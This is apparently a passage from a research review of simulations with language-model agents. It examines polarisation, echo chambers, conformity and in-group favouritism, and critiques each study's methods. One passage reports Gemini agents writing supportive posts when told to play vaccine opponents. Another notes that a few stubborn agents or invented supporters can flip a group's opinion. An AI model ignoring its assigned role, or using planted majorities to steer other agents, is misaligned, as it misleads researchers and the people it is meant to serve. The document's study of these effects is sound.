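The cause was inconsistency between what the agents read, wrote and chose. In one example, a right-wing agent received a message praising the Conservatives for economic growth, personal responsibility and individual freedom, then switched to the Liberals, saying they better served those same values. Such inconsistencies were 6.8 percentage points more common among right-leaning agents than among left-leaning ones.

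Which way the agents leaned depended on the language model. Agents based on GPT-4o and ChatGLM also leaned left, but those based on Llama-3 leaned right. Claude 3 answered only about 10% of the political prompts, so the researchers excluded it.

Piao and colleagues then added a self-check. After each step, the agent had to check whether its message matched its opinion, or whether its change of opinion was plausible. If not, it tried again, and after too many failures it skipped that step. In the pair test, the self-check reduced inconsistency by between 9.4% and 52.2%, depending on the issue. In the full simulation, the two camps became about equal in size. They conclude that polarisation results from the agents' interactions rather than the model's political bias.

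The balance between the camps is less informative than it looks, because the two sides started out equal and the self-check may simply keep agents on the side where they started. The check tests whether a change of opinion is plausible, and according to the preprint, more than 60% of opinion updates failed it at least once. On party allegiance, agents needed over four retries per update on average. The split itself doesn't depend on the self-check, since the original agents also polarised.

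Taking away the agents' choice of contacts is a better test of interaction. When agents could talk only to their original contacts, or only to random ones, no balanced split formed, and one camp ended up with about 75% of all agents. The model and the issues were the same, so the difference is good evidence that choosing contacts matters. The model's bias and pressure from the majority probably convert the smaller camp gradually unless its members can drop the contacts who would convert them.

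The results fit this explanation when the model ran at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Agents replaced 1.32% of their ties per round, less than half the rate at the normal temperature, and ended up less polarised.

### Interventions in a polarised network

Piao and colleagues also tried to reverse the split. They took the party-allegiance simulation at round 35, when the agents had settled into camps, and tested five changes over the next five rounds. Some percentages below are approximations calculated from the published confidence intervals.

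| Intervention | Reduction in polarisation | Reduction in same-camp contact |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 3% | 41% |
| Messages only from moderate opponents | 2% | 100% |
| Telling agents to seek varied contacts | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Telling agents to be open-minded | 11.8% | 7% |
| Adding a neutral influencer who messages everyone | 8.8% | 8% |

Blocking all messages from like-minded agents hardly reduced polarisation. Letting agents choose their contacts helped opinion camps form, but removing that choice afterwards had little effect, at least within five rounds. Telling agents to seek varied contacts failed because the network had almost stopped changing by then.

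The most effective intervention was a prompt telling agents that they did not have confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes. It is also the hardest to apply to people. Language models usually follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that a campaign for open-mindedness would work on voters. In a more realistic test, modelled on a human experiment, agents read about a fictitious study linking open-mindedness to success in life and had to explain the link. This alone reduced polarisation by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. When agents also received messages only from opponents, the effect was significant and larger than that of those messages alone.

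The significance tests in these comparisons treat successive rounds of one simulation as separate observations, even though each round starts from the opinions of the previous one. A very small p-value is therefore weak evidence that a new simulation would rank the interventions in the same order.

The other problem is the measure of polarisation, which is the average distance from neutral. A society in which everyone is strongly left-wing gets the maximum score of 2, the same as one split between two extremes. A lower score therefore means agents became more moderate, but not necessarily that the camps moved closer together. According to the preprint's supplement, random contact affected only the right-leaning camp, a difference the overall score does not show.

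The preprint said that such strategies could readily transfer to human communication, but the journal version calls the results "hypothesis-generating" and says they need testing with people.

### Fixed networks and a built-in recommender

In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the ties between agents fixed and varied the type of network. Each of the 50 agents was based on GPT-4o-mini and had an age, an education level, personality traits, and short-term and long-term memory. The agents discussed an issue for 30 simulated days and reported their opinions each day on a scale from -2 to 2. The paper's detailed example is a discussion of euthanasia.

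A recommender showed each agent only neighbours whose opinions were within two points of its own. An agent at +2 could therefore never hear from anyone with a negative opinion, while a neutral agent could hear from everyone. This design imposed the like-minded exposure that Piao's agents partly chose for themselves, although the researchers report that echo chambers also formed without the recommender.

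The study compared a small-world network, a random network, and a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have far more ties than the other nodes. The table shows how much each measure changed during the simulation. Spread is the variance of opinions, and neighbour disagreement is based on the squared difference between neighbours' opinions.

| Network | Spread, bounded-confidence model | Spread, language-model agents | Neighbour disagreement, language-model agents | Neighbour correlation, language-model agents |
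|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | -0.219 | +0.584 | -0.185 | +0.400 |
| Scale-free | +0.238 | +0.584 | -0.471 | +0.670 |
| Random | +0.002 | +0.936 | +0.164 | +0.486 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that small-world and scale-free networks foster echo chambers and that random networks resist them. They base this on the increase in disagreement between neighbours in the random network. But the spread of opinions also grew most in that network, and neighbours' opinions became more strongly correlated there than in the small-world network.

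The disagreement measure also depends on the spread of opinions. If opinions were unrelated to ties, it would equal the variance and would have risen by about 0.94 in the random network. It rose by only 0.16, so neighbours became more alike relative to the whole population. The random network seems to have been much less resistant to echo chambers than the researchers suggest.

They also treat the growing spread as a sign of realism, because polarisation and echo chambers tend to occur together in real networks. But a simulation can produce the expected outcome for the wrong reason, and their rules gave extreme agents no contact with the other side. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reran the study and averaged five runs. The general trends held, but the numbers differed from the published ones, even with the original code.

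*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) points out that studies of this kind typically use personality traits to make agents look different, without comparing societies that have different mixes of personalities. Wang and colleagues found, however, that agents with more suggestible personalities changed their opinions by an average of 1.09 points, compared with 0.83 for sceptical ones.

Their two remedies reduced the number of extreme opinions in the scale-free network. In the first, agents with extreme views read an argument from the opposing side. In the second, they read general remarks, such as that issues are rarely black and white. This result is more encouraging than the small effect of opposing messages in Piao's simulation, but the remedies were in place from the start, not introduced after camps had formed.

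### Agents that choose whom to follow

The choice of language model can determine whether agents split into opposing clusters. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues let agents occasionally unfollow one account and follow another after reading recent posts. In a simulation about COVID-19 vaccines, ChatGPT agents formed opposing clusters, whereas Gemini agents tended to agree that vaccines were good.

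Gemini's consensus arose at least partly because the model often wrote neutral or even supportive posts when the researchers instructed it to write as a determined opponent of vaccines. This left the anti-vaccine camp barely represented. Researchers might have concluded that the network promotes agreement if they had used only Gemini, or division if they had used only ChatGPT.

Gu and colleagues started their simulations from the posts of real users, about 1,000 in each of three datasets, covering vaccines, the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. They compared the simulated networks with the real ones after 2,000 steps, averaging five runs for each of five language models. On the vaccine data, the language models' error in modularity was between 0.026 and 0.029, compared with 0.064 for a conventional equation-based model. On the election data, the equation-based model better reproduced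 two of the four network measures.

The agents were much worse at predicting changes of mind. Among users who had actually changed their stance, the language models predicted the new one correctly in 34% to 46% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. The best-fitting rate of unfollowing also differed for each dataset, so some of the match in network structure may come from tuning.

When different models were given the same decisions, any two of them chose both the same account to unfollow and the same account to follow only about 30% of the time. They agreed more often on which account to unfollow than on which to follow.

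Gu and colleagues also compared ways of suggesting new accounts. They report that suggesting friends of friends increased polarisation most and suggesting distant members of the network reduced it most. But they define polarisation as the difference between the shares of supporters and opponents, so two equal camps score 0 and complete agreement scores 1. A reported reduction could therefore mean that a minority camp had grown. The effect on network structure is clearer, because suggesting distant members also produced the lowest modularity.

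Agents can also form a divided network without discussing anything. Martin Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* describes a study in which agents with assigned social attributes chose whom to connect with. The resulting network was politically divided, much like a well-known 2009 graph of political ties among people, and male agents connected to female ones more often than the reverse. Because the agents received their politics in advance, the division shows homophily rather than the formation or strengthening of opinions. Even arbitrary details such as names can affect these networks, since GPT-3.5 favours certain names, which can concentrate ties on a few agents until the researchers rename them.

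*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) placed ChatGPT agents in closed discussion groups. The agents tended to become more extreme when they heard mainly from like-minded agents, and the personas assigned to them strongly affected the result. Influence among like-minded agents can therefore be enough to make opinions more extreme, while the choice of contacts can be enough to divide a network. Both happen at once in the simulations by Piao and colleagues.

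In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple platform on which agents based on GPT-4o-mini could post, repost and follow each other. Partisan echo chambers formed, a few agents attracted most of the attention, and posts from more polarised agents spread further. They tested six proposed remedies and found only modest improvements and some harm. A chronological feed distributed attention more evenly but amplified extreme content. Promoting posts that appeal to both sides weakened the link between partisanship and engagement but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

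They suggest that the problems may come from emotional reposting and network growth reinforcing each other. If so, changing the feed alone would not fix them. This is plausible, but real platforms may behave differently. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's chronological feed showed fewer posts from political activists than its algorithmic feed. The side effects of a remedy tested in simulation can depend on which feed it replaces.

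### Are the agents acting out what they have read?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about political polarisation, including claims that partisans avoid each other and become more extreme. Agents might therefore polarise because that text describes people polarising, rather than because the simulation reproduces what polarises people.

There is some support for this. Savcisens (2025) reviews an audit of many language models in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* and says their "us versus them" bias probably comes from the training data. Piao and colleagues also cite a study in which language models generated realistic social networks but overestimated how strongly people sort themselves by politics. One would expect this from models that had learned an exaggerated description of partisans.

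The prompts in Piao's simulation may have encouraged this behaviour. Each agent was told that it cared about the issue and that people were divided into five standpoints. It was also instructed to persuade others and, after seeing another person's opinion, to decide whether it would enjoy talking to them. The prompts did not instruct agents to become extreme or avoid opponents, but someone who "cares about" abortion is less likely to be neutral about it. The wording may therefore partly explain why the neutral group collapsed.

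The five-point scale is another concern, because an agent's answer becomes the opinion it carries into the next round, which makes the measurement part of the process. Piao and colleagues defend self-reports as a standard way to measure human opinions, but people already have their opinions before they take a survey. An agent with mixed views must also choose a single label and then write reasons for it. Having a separate judge rate the agents' messages without seeing their labels would show whether the arguments also became more extreme.

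The researchers answer the charge that the outcome was built in mainly with a control experiment on the theory that the Earth is flat. Within ten rounds, all the agents strongly opposed the theory. The simulation therefore doesn't polarise on every topic, which is good evidence against the objection that the prompts alone force a split. The experiment doesn't answer the objection about training data, because models that reproduced their training data would also agree that the Earth is round and split over abortion, as Americans do.

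They also reply that the split appears with several language models, different starting networks and different starting opinions, which makes it unlikely that one peculiar setting caused the result. But most large language models learn from similar text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments. The main runs also used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the contrast between ChatGPT and Gemini shows that results may not carry over to another model.

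A more informative control would use an invented issue with no history of partisan conflict and assign arguments to each side at random. If agents still formed camps, they could not be repeating training text about that issue. The camps might still reflect a general expectation that groups divide, so researchers should also try neutral prompts that don't mention division or instruct agents to persuade each other.

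To call the result emergent, researchers would need to show that interaction makes the agents do something they would not do alone. A simple control would be to run the same agents for 40 rounds without messages. If the neutral share still fell from 40% to almost nothing, conversation would not be the cause. The pair test is similar, but it lasts only one round and keeps the messages.

The comparison between chosen and fixed contacts meets part of this standard, because the same agents split into two balanced camps in one case and form a large majority in the other. A group outcome that contradicts its members' individual preferences would be a clearer case. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction can overturn individual preferences in this way. Emergence in this sense is compatible with learning from human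 text, because the agents may have learned from that text how to respond to an opponent, while the outcome for the whole network still depends on which agents interact.

The objection about training data matters most when researchers use agents to draw conclusions about people. It matters less for predicting how AI agents will behave, since an agent that imitates a partisan can still cut ties with its opponents, wherever it picked up the tendency. But most agents in use aren't instructed to persuade their contacts of a political opinion every round, so we can't use these simulations to estimate how often agents would divide in practice.

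Simulations that include people give more direct evidence about human behaviour. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler had 122 people join discussions among artificial agents. When the discussion was polarised, participants found it more emotional, became more aware of group identities and expressed less uncertainty. Because the researchers controlled how polarised the agents were, they could attribute these reactions to the discussion. The experiment doesn't test whether discussions would become polarised without their intervention.

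## Conformity and built-in bias in groups of agents

Experiments with fixed connections between agents and only two possible answers are simpler than simulated social networks, so they make it easier to separate the effect of interaction from the language model's own bias. In most of these experiments, agents that hear each other's opinions move towards agreement, and firm camps are less common. Which side they agree on depends on the model, the question and the opinions the group started with.

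### Indifference, polarisation and consensus

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated over 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, in which every agent answered the same question for eight rounds. The questions covered 20 political statements, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", and 40 mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong answer. For the political statements, each agent was given a profile adapted from a real person's. For the mathematics problems, each was given the worked solution to a different problem. The main runs used four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

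In every round, an agent read a short message from each of its contacts. The prompt listed the contacts the agent tended to agree with and those it tended to disagree with. The agent then answered the question five times. Five identical answers counted as an opinion of +1 or -1, and a three-to-two split as +0.2 or -0.2.

El and colleagues describe each group by its net opinion (the average of all opinions) and its conviction (the average of their squares). If 16 agents are at +1 and 16 at -1, the net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, so the group is polarised. If the two halves are at +0.2 and -0.2, the net opinion is still 0 but conviction is only 0.04, so the group is indifferent. In a consensus, net opinion and conviction are both strong.

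Groups typically began indifferent. From round to round, conviction rose, meaning only that each agent answered more consistently, and consensus became more common. The agents had no memory, so without messages they would have faced the same prompt every time. Their first answers therefore serve as a single-agent baseline, and the rise in conviction must come from the messages. The initial indifference is less informative, because the researchers had selected questions on which the agents' repeated answers varied most.

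The study doesn't show how often agents form two camps, because the researchers set the thresholds separately for each model and type of question so that each of the three states would cover about a third of the observations. With Llama on political statements, a group in which 31 of 32 agents firmly agreed would still count as polarised. With GPT-4o-mini, the threshold corresponded to a split of about 69% to 31% among firmly convinced agents.

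### Why the ties favour consensus

El and colleagues explain their results with the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each opinion is either +1 or -1, and the group has an "energy" that stands for social pressure. A friendly tie lowers the energy when the two agents agree and raises it when they disagree. An unfriendly tie does the reverse. Each agent also has a leaning of its own, and answering against it raises the energy. Agents tend to change their answers in ways that lower the energy.

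Temperature stands for randomness. If $h$ is the total pull on an agent towards +1, from its contacts and its own leaning, the agent chooses +1 with probability

$$P(+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h/\mathcal{T}}}$$

With $h = 2$, this is 88% at a temperature $\mathcal{T}$ of 1 and 60% at a temperature of 5. Above a critical temperature, randomness keeps a group undecided. Below it, agents that agree with their contacts rarely change their answers, and conviction builds up. On average, the groups were below their critical temperature for every model and both types of question.

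Whether a decided group agrees or splits depends largely on the ties between its agents. The table shows the fitted influence of a single contact on an agent. A positive value moves the agent towards the contact's opinion, and a negative value moves it away.

| Model | Friendly tie, politics | Unfriendly tie, politics | Friendly tie, mathematics | Unfriendly tie, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
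| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | -0.47 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | -0.01 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.36 |

In most cases, agents moved slightly towards the opinions of their unfriendly contacts, even though the prompt said that the agent tended to disagree with them. Only GPT-4o-mini agents clearly moved away from these contacts' opinions, and only on politics.

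Suppose two pairs of friends are joined by one unfriendly tie, and nobody has a leaning. With Llama's political values, the energy is -(2.34 + 2.34 + 0.32) = -5.00 if all four agree and -(2.34 + 2.34 - 0.32) = -4.36 if the pairs oppose each other. Agreement is more stable because its energy is lower. With GPT-4o-mini's values, the energy is -5.53 for agreement and -6.47 for opposition, so the pairs would tend to stay opposed. But in a random network, unfriendly ties rarely separate two camps this neatly, and the much stronger friendly ties outweigh them. El and colleagues add that a group can also stay divided if its members have strong leanings in opposite directions.

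Their model predicted later opinions from the initial ones alone with 61% to 77% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Predicting that no agent would change sides scored 53% to 65%. Repeated runs with the same agents, question and ties often ended differently, which limits how well any model could predict a single group. The approach also worked for mixed groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that variables with only two values can't capture rich patterns of opinion. For example, they can't distinguish a moderate from an extremist on the same side.

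Communication helped on mathematics. With all four models, more groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. In the fitted model, a friendly contact with the right answer pulled 11% to 17% harder than one with the wrong answer. El and colleagues take this to mean that correct agents have more influence. However, the same pattern would also appear if the agents had a leaning towards the right answer that the fit missed, and the fit estimates leanings from only a rough summary of the persona and the question. On political statements, which have no right answer, the groups' drift was ideological.

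### Starting majorities that hold

A group of identical agents can also get stuck on an opinion that it would not have chosen if it had started evenly split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and chose one of the two opinions to support. Agents had no personas, exchanged no arguments, and did not see their own previous choice.

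Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For almost all models and pairs, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's built-in bias towards the first opinion. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, so that $m = -0.8$, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. Because this is less than the 10% who currently hold the first opinion, that share shrinks further, and the group settles with about 97% holding the second opinion, despite the model's bias against it. With a stronger bias of $h = 0.4$, the agent would choose the first opinion 17% of the time, and that opinion would recover.

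A disfavoured majority can last only if $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is small enough:

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 2$ the limit is about 0.27. With $h = 0.1$ at the same $\beta$, a large group stays on the disfavoured side if more than roughly 60% of its agents start there.

Gemma 3 27B behaved this way when choosing whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. From an even start, its groups always settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex, some groups ended on each side, and when 90% did, almost all groups stayed with biological sex. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the model's groups always returned to renewables. The condition for a lasting disfavoured majority was met by over 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3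 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one.

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents permanently converted a group of 50. On energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. They warn that fewer than 10% can be enough in some cases, though their main example needed far more. An agent reacts to the opinions it sees, so a minority that posts more often could have the same effect as a larger group, and so could a list of invented supporters shown to a single agent.

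They call these outcomes "collective misalignment", meaning that a group holds the opinion it would not choose from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful or false. The set-up makes conformity likely, because an agent's choice depends only on the list and the model's bias. An agent that remembered its own opinion and reasons might keep that opinion longer.

The result matters for clustering because two separate groups of identical agents could start with different majorities and keep opposite opinions indefinitely. An observer might think the groups ran on different models or had different instructions, even though they differed only in their history.

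### Magnified, created and overturned biases

A group's size can also determine which choice it converges on. Flint et al. had randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't, and each remembered its last five encounters. Using four models and 11 pairs of words, they compared the words agents chose before interacting with the words groups converged on.

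In groups of 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened an initial preference, sometimes created one where agents had been neutral, and sometimes reversed the one they had. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies on the pair "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

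Neutral agents can produce a biased group because Flint et al. measured the individual preference with an empty memory. An agent may be neutral at that point but more easily won over by one word than by the other once it has seen both. This difference accumulates over many encounters, and more reliably in a larger group. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but their groups increasingly converged on "African":

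| Group size | Groups converging on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one and the more persuasive word wins. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama on "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen on "Black" and "White".

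Many small, isolated groups running on one model could therefore settle on different words, whereas large groups starting without any history would usually all settle on the same one. This is a reason to expect homogenisation in large populations of identical agents. But agents earned points for agreeing with their partners, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would converge without that incentive. Choosing a word to match a partner is also quite different from holding an opinion about immigration. Flint et al. simulated the largest groups using probabilities recorded from the models, and checked this method against direct runs.

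### Drift to the right, to the left and towards agreement

El and colleagues found that opinions in the political groups they studied mostly drifted to the right. They measured this on 12 statements, six that the right would typically support and six that the left would, so that a general tendency to agree would cancel out. The table shows the share of groups whose net opinion leaned right.

| Model | Before any messages | After eight rounds |
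|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower |

Conformity alone would preserve each group's initial majority, so it can't explain why nearly all of Gemma's left-leaning groups switched to right-leaning answers. Something in the model or the messages must have favoured those answers.

In *Unmasking Conversational Bias in AI Multiagent Systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2025) created artificial echo chambers, in which agents started with the same view on a polarising topic and developed it over several turns. According to a summary by NERDS, Aiello's research group, the agents moved away from their shared view, often towards liberal positions, although one would expect them to reinforce each other. Standard tests that question one model in isolation did not detect this bias.

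*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) gives the best evidence that a model's built-in bias causes its agents' opinions to drift. Republican agents that talked only to each other became more moderate, moving towards the answers of a default agent with no political identity. Democratic agents also moved towards the default, but they had less far to move because it leaned Democratic on most topics. When the researchers fine-tuned the underlying model to favour Republican views, the direction of the drift changed accordingly. Because they changed the bias deliberately, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between existing models.

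Drift towards a default could explain part of the conflict with *Physics of Agents*. An agent told to play a committed Republican may only have room to move left. GPT-4o-mini's groups mostly started on the left, so a move towards a more central default would look like a drift to the right. The choice of questions may matter too, because El and colleagues excluded those that agents answered most consistently, where a model's built-in bias is probably strongest. These explanations are untested, and running both set-ups on the same models and statements would be a good way to check them. Default bias doesn't explain every echo-chamber result, since Ohagi's ChatGPT agents tended to become more extreme among like-minded agents.

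A drift may also have no political direction. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent started out either strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it is. The researchers varied the network from one where agents had ties only to the other side to one where they had ties only to their own.

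Agents using Llama 3.2 3B shifted towards agreement, especially when many ties crossed between groups. When all ties were between groups, this happened even if 90% of agents started out strongly disagreeing. When all ties were within groups (complete homophily), the initial groups mostly survived or broke up slowly into several opinions. Agents using Gemma 3 4B barely moved in any network until the prompt included the distribution of their neighbours' opinions. They then also shifted towards agreement if enough ties crossed between groups. When only 10% started out agreeing, this shift required a network with no ties within groups.

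Gemma's initial stability may partly be a result of the scoring. An agent that accepted an argument moved one point towards its opponent, and one that rejected it moved one point away. But all agents started at the ends of the scale and couldn't move further away, so a group that rejected every argument would look the same as one that ignored them all. The prompt was also ambiguous, because it gave agents the option to "IGNORE" their original opinion, but the software treated this answer as no change.

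It is also unclear whether Llama's agents came to believe that the ship is the same or just tended to agree with the statement. Cau and colleagues say that in an earlier study with the opposite statement, the effect of the wording depended heavily on the model. They tested only two small models and one topic, with one network for each level of homophily.

Newer models also differ from one another. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), groups of agents heard a panel with mixed opinions. Disagreement fell with every model, but different rules best described how opinions changed. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which agents average the opinions they hear but stay partly attached to their initial ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly fitted a common drift towards one point, and Claude Sonnet 5 fitted a movement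 towards one end of the scale. When agents paid attention selectively, GPT-4.1 agents showed homophily and GPT-5.6 Sol agents did not, although both models had fitted the same rule with the panel.

### Controls that a claim of clustering needs

To attribute clusters to interaction, researchers first need a single-agent baseline, in which the same agents answer without messages from others. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, all five models tested with committed personas kept every agent on its assigned side when it answered alone. Researchers can therefore attribute any change of side in the corresponding groups to the other agents. An agent without a persona is a useful second baseline because its answers show where the model's own bias would pull the group.

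The single-agent baseline can't replace tests on groups, since both Flint et al. and Coppolillo and colleagues found biases that appeared only when agents interacted. Testing one group size isn't enough either. In a statement from City St George's, Flint's university in London, co-author Andrea Baronchelli recommends testing a range of sizes because behaviour can change qualitatively with group size. Researchers should also vary the initial majority. If every Gemma group had started evenly divided on the gender question, the opposite consensus would never have appeared.

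Studies also need to test several models, preferably from different companies. If Cau and colleagues had tested only one, they could have concluded either that homophily strongly affects opinions or that it makes almost no difference, depending on the model.

Researchers should also reverse the statement and swap the answer labels. Suppose 70% of agents agree that the ship is the same, and 50% of identical agents agree that it is different. If only the content mattered, the two figures would add up to 100%. The 20-point excess suggests that agreement is inflated by 10 points in each version, and that about 60% really favour "the same". Swapping labels matters even for mathematics. In the study by El and colleagues, the right answer was equally often in either position, yet the share of Llama's answers in one position fell from 39% to 16% as the agents talked. Without balanced positions, this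 shift could have looked like a change of opinion.

The answer format can also affect how much agents' opinions vary. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites a study in which agents dividing up funds kept more diverse opinions when they could form them freely than when they chose from a list.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test for claims about who talks to whom, in which 100 agents discuss AI regulation but never change their stance. The test varies the feed size, the length of the agents' memory and how often they are active, because a cluster that disappears when one of these settings changes may be due more to the software than to the agents.

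## Group loyalty and tribes among agents

Agents with similar opinions are a tribe only if they also favour one another. Agreement alone doesn't prove this, since an agent may side with another because its argument is convincing. Psychologists therefore test group loyalty with meaningless groups. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the minimal-group task, in which an experimenter randomly assigns people to Group A or Group B, then asks them to divide resources between a member of each. People often favour their own group, although they know nothing else about the recipients.

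Language models write about groups much as people do. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found that 44 models were about as positive about their own group as the human writers of typical training text. Models further trained to follow instructions were less hostile to other groups, but no less positive about their own. These findings cover what models write about groups and don't establish how agents treat each other.

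### What a group label does on its own

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) divided 20 agents into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. For 500 turns, the software paired agents at random, and the active agent chose how to treat its partner. A compliment raised trust by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and criticism lowered it by 0.15. Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each condition 20 times.

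When the prompts hid the partner's group, agents trusted both groups about equally. When the labels were visible, average trust was higher within groups than between them, by 0.014 for OLMo and up to 0.100 for Qwen3. Agents were more generous to their own group but did not criticise or gossip more. For example, Qwen3 agents complimented members of their own group 14.6 percentage points more often and cooperated with them 15.8 points more often. These differences give their own group an advantage of about 0.054 trust points per interaction (0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20), which an auditor who counted only the types of action would miss.

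Lee cautions that the final trust gap depends on the simulation's rules. Agents also saw their own trust scores, so early differences could influence later choices. With Falcon, making the labels visible lowered average trust between groups to 0.62 but left trust within groups at 0.67. In the network of agents with high mutual trust, only Qwen3 and Falcon agents clustered by label, and only weakly, with assortativity of about 0.09 and 0.08. The other four models showed a bias but did not separate into two groups.

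Lee also limited how often agents could cooperate or offer an alliance, expecting scarcity to increase favouritism. Favouritism did not increase significantly for any model, and the average bias of Llama's agents fell from 0.033 to 0.009.

A second study by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), used a minimal-group task. According to Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, its agents favoured their own group in a single allocation in which they gave up nothing. Some models sometimes refuse to take part. In one version, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and about 2% with one. The answers it did give showed modest favouritism. A study that ignores refusals can therefore make a model look more prone to discriminate than it is.

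### When generosity has a cost

Chen tested whether agents still favour their own group when they could keep the points for themselves. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points. In one version it had to give all ten away, and in the other it could keep some. Favouritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group minus the number given to the other, so a split of 8 to 2 scores 6.

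Of the 15 OpenAI models tested, 12 showed a large label effect in the free version. Without any shared history, the label raised their favouritism by a median of about 6 points. When agents could keep points, the median effect was about 2 points. The prompt's wording explains part of the difference. The free version told agents that they would receive nothing either way, and deleting that sentence cut the share of ten-to-nothing splits from more than half to 25%.

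In the costly version, what agents had seen in earlier rounds affected favouritism more than the label did. This history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 models, and agents extended the favouritism to strangers with the same label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones. In one script each group favoured itself, and in another the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows how much the label alone raised favouritism, and the level of favouritism after each script in the costly version.

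| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Each group favoured itself | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | -5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 2.24 | 7.62 | -8.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | -6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | -5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | -0.08 | 0.83 | -3.23 |

Chen concludes that agents conform to behaviour they have observed and have no attachment to the group itself. The negative scores are the best evidence for this. They also count against the idea that agents are acting out what they have read about group loyalty, because such an agent would not favour outsiders after watching its own group do so. Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

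Whether a population becomes a tribe may therefore depend on its first few rounds. When GPT-6 Astra agents played each other, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Each saw the others being fair and stayed fair, although the same model took sides after reading a history of favouritism. These agents resemble the groups in the conformity experiments that kept whichever majority they started with. The label still matters in live games, because a slight initial preference for it probably creates the history that agents later follow.

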